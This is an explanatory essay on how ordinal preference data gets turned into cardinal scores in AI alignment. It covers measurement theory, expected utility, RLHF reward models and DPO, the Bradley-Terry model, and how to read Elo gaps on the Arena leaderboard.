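# Rankings and magnitudes in AI alignment: what is lost when ordinal data is treated as cardinal

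## What separates a ranking from a measurement?

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to act as people intend. Much of its evidence comes from comparisons, in which someone reads two answers that a chatbot has given to the same question and marks the better one. Such a judgment is ordinal, meaning that it records which option is better but not by how much. The methods that use these judgments usually need cardinal information, which covers the relative sizes of differences in value, such as whether the step from a poor answer to a decent one is larger than the step from a decent one to an excellent one. Developers train language models on numbers derived from comparisons, and public leaderboards turn votes between models into scores. Economists and philosophers faced the same difficulty long before, when they asked how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, and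 how someone unsure which moral theory is true should weigh a theory that only ranks acts against one that assigns them quantities.

In all these cases, the missing magnitudes have to come from somewhere. An exact account of the information that a set of numbers carries helps to identify their source.

### What the numbers leave free

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider whether human sensation can be measured. The committee debated for seven years without agreeing. One member held that a law relating the strength of a sensation to the strength of its stimulus was meaningless until someone explained what adding sensations means. Stevens (1946) replied in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* that the dispute was about the meaning of the word "measurement". He defined measurement as assigning numerals to things according to rules,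 and argued that different rules produce different kinds of scale. Each kind is identified by its permissible transformations, which are the changes one can make to the numbers while they still serve every purpose they served before.

The hardness of minerals is Stevens's example of an ordinal scale. The numbers show only which mineral is harder, so any strictly increasing function can be applied to them without losing information. Three minerals ranked 1, 2, 3 could equally be numbered 1, 4, 9 or 1, 2, 1000. Temperature in Celsius is on an interval scale. Converting to Fahrenheit multiplies each reading by 1.8 and adds 32, which changes the zero point and the size of the unit but keeps equal differences equal. Length is on a ratio scale. Zero means no length, so only the unit can be chosen, such as inches or feet.

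| Scale | Permissible transformation | Example | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | any strictly increasing function | hardness of minerals | which of two values is greater |
| Interval | x becomes kx + c, with k positive | temperature in Celsius | ratios of differences |
| Ratio | x becomes kx, with k positive | length | ratios of the values themselves |

A claim about the numbers is therefore meaningful only if its truth stays the same under every permissible transformation of them. "Meaningless" here is a technical term for a claim whose truth depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers. "Today is twice as warm as yesterday" is meaningless in this sense because it is true of 20 and 10 degrees Celsius but false of the same temperatures in Fahrenheit, 68 and 50. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) argues that if inches and centimeters are equally legitimate, no conclusion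 about length should depend on which one is used.

Treating a ranking as a measurement usually causes problems when someone takes an average. Applying an increasing function to the scores keeps the same item at the median but can change which item is at the mean. Psychologists nonetheless took means of ordinal data all the time, often with fruitful results, and Stevens thought that outlawing the practice would do no good, since the error is only as large as the inequality of the steps between successive ranks. That defense is fair where there is independent reason to think the steps are roughly equal. Otherwise, the ranking gives no way to tell how large the error is.

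The same problem arises when choices involve risk. Suppose someone ranks three options, A, B and C, from worst to best, and we assign them the values 0, 4 and 10. A gamble with an even chance of A or C has an expected value (the average of the values, each weighted by its probability) of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5, so it is better than B. If we change B's value to 6, the ranking and the gamble's expected value stay the same, but B is now better than the gamble. Both sets of values fit the ranking perfectly, so the ranking alone can't determine whether to choose the gamble or B.

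An interval scale determines whether a gamble is better than a sure option. If A, B and C have values 0, 4 and 10, an even chance of A or C is worth 5 and beats B at 4. Doubling the values and adding 1 gives 1, 9 and 21, and the gamble, now worth 11, still beats B at 9. Multiplying every value by a positive k and adding c does the same to every expected value, so it cannot change their order. The ratio of differences also stays fixed, since B lies 4/10 of the way from A to C on the first scale and 8/20 of the way on the second. For three options, that fraction is all the cardinal information there is. Saying that C is two and a half times as good as B requires a ratio scale, because that is true of 10 and 4 but false of 21 and 9.

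A ranking is enough to settle some choices between gambles. If B ranks above A, an even chance of B or C is better than an even chance of A or C, however much better B is than A. But a ranking isn't enough when a gamble offers a chance of something better at the risk of something worse, which is the case in most interesting decisions.

### How choices between lotteries fix the distances

Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, proposed deriving fractions such as 0.4 from choices between lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains the procedure, which works as follows for the three options above.

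1. Give the worst option, A, and the best, C, any two numbers, the larger one to C. Zero and 1 are convenient.
2. Offer the person a choice between B for certain and a lottery that yields C with probability p and A otherwise.
3. Vary p until the person is indifferent between the two. Say this happens at p = 0.4.
4. Give B the expected value of that lottery: 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4.

Any other option between A and C gets its number in the same way. Suppose a fourth option, D, gets 0.7. An even gamble between B and D is then as good as a gamble that replaces each prize with its matching lottery over A and C. This second gamble yields C with probability 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.55. Every lottery reduces in this way to some chance of the best option, C, and otherwise the worst, A. Someone who prefers a larger chance of C will therefore rank lotteries by the expected value of these numbers, which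 are the person's utilities.

The only free choices were the numbers given to A and C in step 1. Once those are set, the indifference at 0.4 determines B's value. If A and C are 0 and 10, B is 4, and if they are 1 and 21, B is 9. Any two utility functions that fit the same choices therefore differ only by a positive multiplier and an added constant. This makes utility an interval scale, meaning that only its zero and unit are arbitrary. Squaring the values is no longer permissible, because it would turn 0, 4 and 10 into 0, 16 and 100, and the lottery that should match B would be worth 40 instead of 16.

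Each answer in this procedure is a comparison, and no one reports a magnitude. The comparisons still determine the distances between options because some of the options are lotteries, so a ranking of a rich enough set of options already contains a measurement.

The construction works only for preferences that meet four conditions. Von Neumann and Morgenstern stated these conditions as axioms and proved that a person's preferences satisfy them if and only if some utility function represents the person as maximizing expected utility. This function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

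- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person finds one at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then a lottery with some chance of B is at least as good as the same lottery with A in B's place.

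The first two give the ranking, with its best and worst options. Continuity guarantees that step 3 ends in an answer. Independence licenses the replacement of a prize by a lottery of equal worth. (A technical assumption, that people treat a lottery over lotteries according to the ordinary laws of probability, sits in the background.)

People have doubted all four. Many say that no probability of death, however small, would be worth accepting for a chance of $10, which breaks continuity; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that the same people would cross a street to pick up a dropped $10 bill. Independence is in more serious trouble, because of a case that the economist Maurice Allais introduced in the early 1950s. Someone will draw one of 100 numbered tickets. The first lottery pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. The second pays $2,400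 on every ticket, and many people prefer it. Now change both lotteries so that tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing. Many of the same people switch, and take the 33 chances of $2,500 over the 34 chances of $2,400. Writing u for utility, the first preference requires that

0.34 u($2,400) > 0.33 u($2,500) + 0.01 u($0),

and the second requires the opposite. No assignment of numbers to the three sums will do. For someone with these preferences the construction does not give an imprecise utility scale; it gives none.

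Even when the axioms hold, the number may not measure how much better one thing is than another. Reading 0.4 as "B is four tenths of the way from A to C in value" assumes that people value a lottery at the average value of its prizes. A person who dislikes risk for its own sake would demand a higher chance of C before giving up a certain B, so B would score higher even though the person liked it no better. This makes no difference if the score is used only to predict choices between gambles.

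### Two scales share no unit

Even a flawless utility scale doesn't allow comparisons between people. Suppose two people both rank a holiday in Amsterdam below one in Bangkok and Bangkok below Cardiff, and make identical choices among all lotteries over the three. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's illustration, the options range from living hell to a dream come true for one person, and from bad to quite bad for the other. Their choices can't reveal this difference, because each person's choices fix only the relative sizes of the gaps between options on that person's own scale. Multiplying one person's utilities by ten and leaving the other's unchanged would therefore represent their choices equally well.

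Changing the scale used for one person can change which policy has the higher total. Suppose that switching from one policy to another gives the first person a gain of 3 and the second a loss of 2, for a net gain of 1. If we multiply the second person's scale by ten, the loss becomes 20 and the switch produces a net loss of 17, although nothing about either person has changed.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes two ways to compare welfare between people. A unit comparison gives the ratio between one person's gain or loss and another's. A level comparison states that one person is at least as well off under one option as another person is under the same or a different option. Each is meaningful only if there are limits on how the welfare scales may be transformed. If each person's scale W may be replaced by aW + b, with any positive a and any b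 chosen separately for each person, neither comparison is meaningful. If everyone must share the same a but b may differ, the scales have unit comparability. They have level comparability if any increasing transformation is allowed, as long as the same one is applied to everyone.

A common unit and a common level are independent conditions. Two thermometers with equal degrees but different, unknown zeros have only a common unit, so they can show which of two rooms warmed up more but not which is warmer. A single hardness ranking has only a common level, so it shows which of two minerals is harder but not which of two gaps in hardness is wider. Unit comparability is enough for adding up gains and losses, because each person's constant b appears in the total for every option and cancels when the totals are compared. A rule that favors whoever is worst off needs comparable levels.

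The scales don't have to belong to people. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) applies the same definitions to moral theories. Its scale is choiceworthiness, the strength of a theory's reasons for choosing an option. Two theories are unit-comparable when it makes sense to say that the difference in choiceworthiness between two options on one theory is k times the difference between two options on the other. In machine learning, the scales can also belong to prompts, the requests that users type into a language model.

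### Where a language model's training needs magnitudes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way of shaping how a language model answers. People read two of the model's answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Some interfaces also ask how much better it is. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on RLHF, describes an eight-point scale, used for early versions of Anthropic's Claude, that ran from one answer being much better to the other being much better. But according to the lecture, almost everyone reduces the labels to one "chosen" and one "rejected" answer before training, which keeps the order of the two answers and discards any strength of preference the annotators expressed.

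Developers then train a reward model on these pairs. This is usually a language model with its output layer changed to produce a single number for a prompt and an answer. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that training pushes the chosen answer's score above the rejected one's using the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two scores into a probability of being chosen. Because the formula uses only differences, adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. Annotators compare answers to the same prompt, so the constant could even differ from prompt to prompt. The comparisons alone therefore give no level comparability between prompts.

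In the last stage the reward model scores new answers, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model (the "policy", in the jargon) so that high-scoring answers become more likely. If this goes too far, the model learns too much from the particular reward and gets worse on material unlike its training data, a failure that Lambert calls over-optimization. The standard remedy is a KL penalty, a cost for moving the model's output probabilities away from those of the starting model. Training then aims to maximize

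expected reward − β × KL(trained model, starting model).

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is the average, over the answers the trained model gives, of the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's probability under the trained model and its probability under the starting model. It is zero if the two models agree and grows as the trained model concentrates on answers that the starting model seldom gave. The number β sets how heavily training penalizes this divergence.

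This is the first point at which the method needs magnitudes. Picking the best of several answers requires only their order, and so does maximizing expected reward if the trained model can put all its probability on the top answer to each prompt. The penalty discourages this, so the model has to spread its probability over several answers, which amounts to choosing a lottery. The best solution gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(reward/β). Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, A, B and C, equally likely at the start, and β = 5. Rewards of 0, 4 and 10 lead to a model that gives A 9% of the time, B 21% and C 70%. Rewards of 0, 6 and 10 keep the same ranking but lead to 9%, 28% and 63%. Doubling all the rewards also changes the result unless β doubles too, but adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to the prompt does not.

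Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), released in May 2023, pursues the same objective as RLHF, as Lambert notes, but without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It uses the solution above in reverse, deriving the reward from the trained model. If the trained model were the best solution for some reward, then an answer's reward would equal β times the logarithm of the ratio of its trained probability to its starting probability, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's, so DPO puts these log-ratios in place of the scores in the reward model's training formula and adjusts the language model directly on the chosen and rejected answers. The magnitudes remain in the language model's own probabilities, and they still depend on the same formula for predicting choices from score differences.

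Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not justify treating annotators' rankings as magnitudes. Lambert describes it as the result RLHF relies on when it fits a single number to human preferences, and objects that essentially none of its conditions hold. People's preferences drift during and after labeling, depend on how a question is framed, can be circular when the options are complex, and have many dimensions, which the reward reduces to one. These objections concern the annotators' consistency, and better annotators might meet some of them. But the theorem also needs a ranking of lotteries, and annotators compare only finished answers. Even an annotator who satisfied every axiom would report only that C is better than B and B better than A, which fits scores for A, B and C of 0, 4, 10 and 0, 6, 10 equally well. The distances in a reward model come from how often people choose one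 answer over another, together with an assumption about what those frequencies mean.

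## How does the Bradley-Terry model get distances from wins and losses?

Suppose many people compare three answers to a prompt, and B beats A in 75% of comparisons while C beats B in 90%. These results rank the answers A, B, C from worst to best. They also show that people favor C over B more consistently than B over A. The Bradley-Terry model turns more consistent preferences into larger distances, so it places C farther from B than B is from A.

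The model gives each item a positive number, called its strength, and assumes that an item's chance of winning is its share of the two strengths in the contest:

P(B beats A) = strength of B / (strength of B + strength of A).

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo devised the Bradley-Terry model in the 1920s to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth recount in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023).

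The formula is easiest to use with odds, an item's chance of winning divided by its chance of losing. The odds that B beats A equal B's strength divided by A's. B's 75% win rate against A means odds of 3 to 1, and C's 90% win rate against B means odds of 9 to 1, so if A has strength 1, B has 3 and C has 27. Taking natural logarithms turns these ratios into differences. The log-strengths, usually called scores, are 0 for A, ln 3 ≈ 1.10 for B and ln 27 ≈ 3.30 for C. The gap between B and C is therefore ln 9 ≈ 2.20, twice the gap between A and B.

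In this form, the chance that one item beats another is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the difference between their scores. This S-shaped curve is the logistic function. It serves as the model's link function, which is the curve assumed to turn d into a probability of winning. The model also predicts results for pairs that nobody has compared. C should beat A with odds of 27 to 1, or 96.4% of the time.

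The Bradley-Terry formula follows from a single condition that the statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1955. The condition is that odds multiply along a chain, so if B beats A at 3 to 1 and C beats B at 9 to 1, then C must beat A at 27 to 1. Because the odds multiply, their logarithms add. If each item's score is the logarithm of its odds against a reference item A, then the log-odds of C against B equal C's score minus B's, which is the Bradley-Terry model. Good's condition concerns only how often items win, so treating the scores as amounts of value requires a further assumption.

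### Fitting scores to results

In practice, analysts have counts of wins and have to estimate the probabilities. Maximum likelihood estimation chooses the scores that would have made the observed results most probable. It maximizes the sum, over all comparisons, of

ln [1 / (1 + e^(−(winner's score − loser's score)))].

Reward-model training uses the same sum, with a neural network supplying the scores. Analysts fix the scores' arbitrary constant by convention, such as making the scores add up to zero. L. R. Ford proved in 1957 that there is then exactly one finite solution if and only if the results are strongly connected. This means that for any division of the items into two groups, some item in each group has beaten an item in the other.

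*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens when this condition fails. If C has won every comparison, raising its score always makes the results more probable, so its best-fitting score is infinite. Analysts can get a finite score by adding a penalty on large scores, but the size of C's lead then depends on the penalty they chose.

This problem is common in alignment data. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) point out in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that preference datasets typically compare each pair of answers only once, and a single comparison is always unanimous. If each answer's score could be set independently, each winner's lead would grow without limit. But a reward model computes all its scores with the same parameters, so training on one pair also changes the scores of similar answers. The distance between two answers therefore depends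 largely on how consistently people chose within similar pairs.

### Inconsistency as the source of distance

The Bradley-Terry model can find distances between answers only because people contradict themselves or one another. A perfectly consistent judge's choices reveal only the order of the answers. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) prove in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* that even unlimited comparisons of this kind can leave a language model far worse than the best one that training could have produced.

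The idea of measuring distance by confusion goes back to Gustav Fechner, whose 1860 book founded the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli. People who lift two similar weights sometimes misjudge which is heavier. As one weight increases, they become more likely to judge it heavier than the other, and Fechner used the rate at which this probability rises as a measure of sensitivity. Dzhafarov and Colonius (2011) argue in *The Fechnerian Idea* that his central contribution was to add up these sensitivities along the range between two stimuli to get the subjective distance between them. Neither of his derivations of his law assumed that all just-noticeable differences feel equally large, although many later accounts attribute this simpler postulate to him.

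In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Louis Thurstone applied the idea to qualities that have no physical measure, such as the excellence of handwriting. He assumed that a person's impression of a specimen varies from one occasion to the next. The person prefers whichever specimen makes the better impression at that moment, so the preference between two specimens of similar quality often reverses. Thurstone spaced the specimens so that the impressions of each formed a normal distribution, or bell curve. He presented this spacing as a definition and called the resulting scale "at best an artificial construct".

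For paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model is equivalent to a version of Thurstone's model with slightly different noise. In that version, the difference between two impressions follows a logistic distribution instead of a normal one, as Yellott explains in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (1977).

The noise therefore sets the unit of the scores, and anything that adds noise changes the distances. Suppose the judges in the example become careless and choose at random in one comparison out of five. B's win rate over A falls from 75% to 70%, and C's over B from 90% to 82%. The first gap shrinks from 1.10 to 0.85 and the second from 2.20 to 1.52, so their ratio falls from 2 to 1.8, although answers A, B and C have not changed.

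### What more data can settle

The same two win rates give different distances under different assumptions:

| How the win rates are read | Gap from A to B | Gap from B to C | Ratio of gaps | B's position between A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-strengths, logistic link | 1.10 | 2.20 | 2 | 33% of the way |
| Scores with a normal link | 0.67 | 1.28 | 1.9 | 34% of the way |
| Strengths themselves | 2 | 24 | 12 | 8% of the way |

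The logistic link predicts that C beats A 96.4% of the time and the normal link predicts 97.5%, so further comparisons can decide between them. This would take about a thousand comparisons of A with C, even if the other two rates were known exactly. Thurstone proposed testing other noise distributions against data. In practice the two links usually give very similar results, as Hamilton and colleagues note, but they diverge when one item nearly always wins. On the logistic link, a 99.9% win rate implies a gap 6.3 times as large as a 75% win rate does, compared with only 4.6 times on the normal link.

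No number of comparisons can determine whether value corresponds to strength or to log-strength. A person who values A, B and C at 1, 3 and 27 and uses the share formula will predict the same probability for every contest as a person who values them at 0, 1.10 and 3.30 and uses the logistic curve. Asking people to choose among three or more answers doesn't help either. If each impression is a score plus random noise, exponentiating it gives a strength multiplied by a random factor, and the largest impression is still the largest. The two readings differ over whether the noise is the same size everywhere on the scale of value or grows in proportion to value. Choices can't settle this because they show only which impression was largest.

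Zermelo reported strengths, while Bradley and Terry remarked that the logarithms of these strengths fall on a linear scale, according to *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* In 1961, the psychologist Warren Torgerson considered a similar choice, whether people compare stimuli by ratios or by differences. He concluded that if people perceive only one kind of relation between stimuli, calling it a ratio or a difference is a "decision, not a discovery" (quoted in Hagerty and Birnbaum, 1978).

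The choice between the strength and log-strength scales can change which option is better. Suppose someone can choose between answer B for certain and a gamble with a 20% chance of C and an 80% chance of A. On the log-strength scale, B lies 33% of the way from A to C, so B is better than the gamble. On the strength scale, B lies only 8% of the way, so the gamble is better. The logarithm is increasing, so it preserves the ranking, but it is not a permissible transformation of an interval scale.

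### Obvious differences and important ones

Whitfill and Slocum object that choice frequencies can badly misrepresent importance. They imagine one pair of answers that are identical except for an obvious spelling error in one, and another pair in which one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. Nearly everyone would choose the better answer in both pairs, so the Bradley-Terry model would assign both pairs the same gap. Annotators without medical training may even miss the dangerous advice more often than the misspelled word, in which case the model would assign the spelling correction the larger gap.

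Thurstone identified a related problem in a second 1927 paper, *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, which showed that equal win rates imply equal distances only if the items are equally ambiguous. Suppose judges' impressions of handwriting specimen B vary 1.5 times as much as their impressions of specimen A, and their impressions of specimen C vary 1.5 times as much as those of B. B can then beat A 71% of the time, and C can beat B just as often, even though the distance from B to C is 1.5 times the distance from A to B. Thurstone thought equal ambiguity was probably a safe assumption for lifted weights, which experimenters make look identical, but unlikely to hold for English compositions, which are much more like a chatbot's answers.

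Some reward models drop the assumption that the distribution of possible quality ratings has the same fixed shape for every answer. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes one that learns the whole distribution for each answer and includes Bradley-Terry as a special case. It was 2.9% to 7.4% more accurate than earlier reward models on benchmarks. But to make its scores reflect absolute quality more closely, the developers added labels that marked answers as good, normal or bad, information that comparisons don't contain.

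The best defense of the model is that in some settings the noise in people's judgments does depend on the size of the difference. When people compare two weights by lifting them, they confuse the weights more often the closer they are, and a balance can confirm the true difference. Thurstone also reported that scales that assume normally distributed noise agreed very closely with experimental data. When items vary in one respect and are about equally easy to judge, how often people mistake their order is a reasonable measure of how close they are.

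Fechner's method of adding up small steps also suggests a way to measure the distance in the medical example. Nearly unanimous choices give poor estimates of distance, because a 99% win rate implies a gap of 4.6 and a 99.9% win rate a gap of 6.9, and a hundred comparisons are too few to reliably distinguish the two rates. Researchers could instead write a series of answers between the dangerous advice and the accurate advice, each only slightly safer than the last, and add up the gaps between neighbors. If this took many steps and correcting the spelling took one, the medical improvement would get the larger distance.

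This helps with near-certain choices, but the total still measures how many differences people can notice, not how much they matter. A text with forty spelling errors can also become a clean one in many noticeable steps. The same problem arises when people compare weights by lifting them. By Weber's law, a difference is just noticeable when it is a fixed proportion of the weight, so people confuse 100 grams with 110 about as often as they confuse 1,000 grams with 1,100. The win rates are about the same, although the second difference is ten times the first in grams. A balance can correct for this, but there is no comparable instrument for the quality of an answer.

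Whitfill and Slocum also asked annotators how much they would pay to get one answer instead of another. The amounts were more peaked than a logistic distribution, with thinner tails. This is weak evidence against the model, which assumes logistic noise in repeated judgments of the same pair but allows any distribution of gaps across different pairs. The spelling and medical example is a more serious challenge because it would hold even if the noise were logistic.

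### Preferences that no scores can reproduce

With three answers and only two win rates, some set of scores always fits exactly. Comparing A with C provides the first test. The model predicts that C will win 96.4% of the time, and an observed rate of 92% would contradict it even though the ranking would stay the same. With 100 items, there are 4,950 possible pairs but only 99 free differences in score, so the model makes thousands of predictions that could fail.

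Cycles are the clearest case where the model fails. If rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock, each 70% of the time, no scores can reproduce the pattern. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best fit gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Changing the link function wouldn't help. Fang and colleagues explain that in any model whose win rates rise with the difference in scores, if B usually beats A and C usually beats B, then C must beat A at least as often as B beats A and at least as often as C beats B. In the running example, C would have to beat A at least 90% of the time. A different curve might fit a rate of 92%, but no model of this kind could fit a rate of 85%.

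Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out which preferences a Bradley-Terry reward model can represent. For each prompt, it must be possible to assign every answer a positive number so that, in each pair people compare, the odds of one answer beating the other equal the ratio of their numbers. They prove that this holds whenever the winning and losing answers to a prompt are drawn independently of each other. Conversely, any preferences the model can represent could have come from such independent draws.

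Developers can take the winning answers from a strong language model and the losing ones from a weak model. An answer's score is then the logarithm of how many times more likely the strong model was to write it than the weak one. Suppose the two models' answers differ only in a harmless verbal habit, which appears in 90% of the strong model's answers and 10% of the weak model's. Answers with the habit score ln 9 ≈ 2.2 and answers without it score −2.2, a gap of 4.4, even if no reader cares about the habit.

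Pukdee and colleagues warn that the model may be wrong for a dataset in which someone made each winning answer by editing the losing one, such as by correcting a spelling error, because the two answers are then not independent. This dependence doesn't prove that the model fits badly. If each answer appears in only one pair, some set of scores will always fit, so the data can't test the model.

Training still produces scores when the preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model. Pukdee and colleagues prove that training finds the Bradley-Terry model whose predicted win rates are closest to the true ones in KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The distances then depend on how often people compare each pair. Suppose C beats A 92% of the time and people compare each of the three pairs 100 times. The best-fitting distance from A to C is 2.9. If they compare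 A with C 1,000 times and the other two pairs still 100 times each, with the same win rates, the distance falls to 2.5.

The scores may not show that the Bradley-Terry model fits the preferences poorly. In an experiment with artificial data, Pukdee and colleagues started with preferences that fit the model exactly, then altered them so that no scores could fit them, while keeping the closest Bradley-Terry model the same. With 131,072 comparisons, training approached the same scores in both cases. The predicted win rates were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the original preferences and 6.6 for the altered ones, so detecting the misfit required comparing predicted and actual win rates.

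## What does a gap in Elo points between two AI models mean?

The most closely watched use of the Bradley-Terry model in AI is a public leaderboard called Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, two models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie before the site reveals the models' names. On November 22, 2026, Arena (2026) ranked 427 models on 9.2 million votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points, seven ahead of Gemini 4 Argon.

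A seven-point lead means that Carbon should win about 51 of every 100 comparisons with Argon. This interpretation depends on several conventions, some of which change the distances between models but barely change their order.

### From votes to points

Arena fits Bradley-Terry scores to all the votes at once. Bradley-Terry does not allow for ties, so Arena counts each decisive vote as two wins for the preferred model and each tie as one win for each model (Huang, Shen et al., 2025, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*). Arena also shows new and leading models to voters more often than others and reweights the votes to compensate.

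Arena then converts the scores to the scale of Elo ratings, which come from chess. Arena says it multiplies the fitted coefficients by 400 and adds 1,000, a change it calls "purely cosmetic", but this description leaves out the base of the logarithms used for the coefficients. Chess ratings use base 10, so a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, or a win rate of 91%. If Arena multiplied natural logarithms by 400, as the formula printed by Huang and colleagues implies, the same gap would mean odds of only 2.7 to 1, or 73%.

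Arena's published margins of error indicate that it follows the chess convention. It gives Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has 124,742 votes, a margin of ±2 points. Even if every opponent's score were known exactly, the smallest possible margin with that many votes would be about 0.0095 natural-log units at 95% confidence, after allowing for ties. That is 1.6 points on the chess scale but 3.8 points on the other scale, which is more than the published margin.

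Only differences between scores affect the predictions, so Arena has to choose a reference point for the scale. It sets one older model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 points and scores the others relative to it. Huang and colleagues set the same model to zero in their analysis, which didn't change the rankings.

### What a gap predicts

On the chess convention, the expected win rate of the higher-scoring model is

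1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400)).

| Gap in points | Odds of winning | Expected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.04 to 1 | 51% |
| 50 | 1.33 to 1 | 57% |
| 100 | 1.78 to 1 | 64% |
| 200 | 3.16 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |

These win rates count a tie as half a win. If a model wins 49% of its battles against another, ties 30% and loses 21%, its win rate is 64% and it leads by 100 points. If Arena dropped the ties, the same model would win 70% of the remaining battles and lead by 147 points.

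Arena also publishes a version of the board without ties, which shows the effect in real scores. Llama 3 70B, an older model from Meta, ranks 310th on both versions, but it trails the leader by 249 points with ties and by 356 without them. Those gaps correspond to win rates for the leader of 81% and 89%. Dropping ties also stretches some distances more than others. The gap from Gemini 2.5 Pro down to Llama 3 70B is 2.9 times the gap from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 down to Gemini 2.5 Pro with ties, and 3.3 times without them. The ratios of differences therefore change between the two boards, although an interval scale is supposed to preserve them.

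The gap in Elo points between two models can be used to predict how often one will beat the other among Arena's voters, on the prompts they type. Braun and Forell (2026), in *(Towards) Scalable Reliable Automated Evaluation with Large Language Models*, offer a rule of thumb in which gaps under 50 points are practical ties, gaps of 50 to 150 are moderate differences in quality, and larger gaps are strong differences that users can perceive. A 150-point gap corresponds to a win rate of about 70%, which shows that voters can perceive some difference but not that the difference is strong, because it could be slight but easy to spot.

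Suppose two models each lead a third by seven Elo points. The first writes slightly more attractive answers and wins 51% of the time on every kind of prompt. The second wins half the time on 49 prompts out of 50, but always wins on the remaining one, where its answer is right and the third model's is dangerously wrong. Its overall win rate is (49 × 0.5 + 1)/50, which is also 51%. If voters mistakenly preferred the third model's answer in a quarter of those dangerous cases, the second model's lead would fall to about 3.5 points, although its answers would be just as good.

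Arena partly addresses this problem with separate boards for kinds of prompt, such as coding and mathematics. A board restricted to the rare prompts would reveal the difference between these two models. But someone has to know which prompts to isolate, and votes in even a narrow category can reflect appeal as well as correctness. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* describes a board on which users compare websites built by two models. Votes there reward the skills needed to make an application appealing as well as those needed to make it work as the user intended.

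### Removing style from the score

In August 2024, LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, tried to separate style from content. Its method adds four measurements of each answer to the Bradley-Terry model: its length and its numbers of headers, bold passages and list items. The predicted log-odds of a win are then the difference in the models' scores plus a weighted sum of the differences in style. Fitting the weights and scores together estimates how much of a model's success comes from style.

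Arena reports that after the correction, two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place.

The size of a gap depends heavily on whether the leaderboard controls for style. Gemini 2.5 Pro leads Claude 3 Opus, a model from early 2024, by 196 points on Arena's board without style control, but by only 123 with it. The implied win rate falls from 76% to 67%. Both figures can be right because the larger gap predicts what voters will choose when they see the models' actual answers, while the smaller one predicts what they would choose if the answers had the same length and formatting, which they rarely do.

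It isn't obvious which of these a user should care about. A clear layout can make an answer more useful, and when it does, the correction removes some real quality. The correction also doesn't remove the effect of style features that the four measurements miss, such as flattery.

### Other boards and other dates

A score of 1,500 doesn't mean a model is twice as good as one with 750, since Arena could have fixed Mixtral's score at any number. For the same reason, scores from different leaderboards aren't comparable. Gemini 2.5 Pro has 1,445 points on LMArena's live board but 1,124 in an example included with *Arena-Rank*, the open-source package that computes the scores. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) rates models on their results in ten games, including chess and poker, using the same 400-point formula but setting the weakest model to zero.

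A gap on one board doesn't apply to another either, because the prompts differ. On the day Gemini 4 Carbon led the overall text board by seven points, it led Arena (2026)'s board for software prompts by one point.

Scores are harder to compare over time. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* treats scores from different periods as comparable because Mixtral's score is fixed. Fixing one model's score determines the constant added to every score, but the gaps between models would still shrink if people voted less consistently.

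Arena has made changes of this kind. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in September 2025 the site began removing votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns, which should widen the gaps if those votes were close to random. In May 2026 it began counting votes from battles inserted into ordinary chats with a single model. These chats have longer and harder prompts, and their battles produce no ties. Voters also favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been chatting with, so Arena added corrections for both biases.

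Even when the voters and prompts stay the same, equal Elo gaps do not necessarily mean equal progress. A model that leads its predecessor by 50 points wins 57% of their head-to-head comparisons, whether it has stopped making blatant errors or has only improved its tone. When both models answer most everyday questions correctly, voters have little besides tone to judge them by, and a large improvement in mathematics may barely change the score.

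### How firm is the order at the top?

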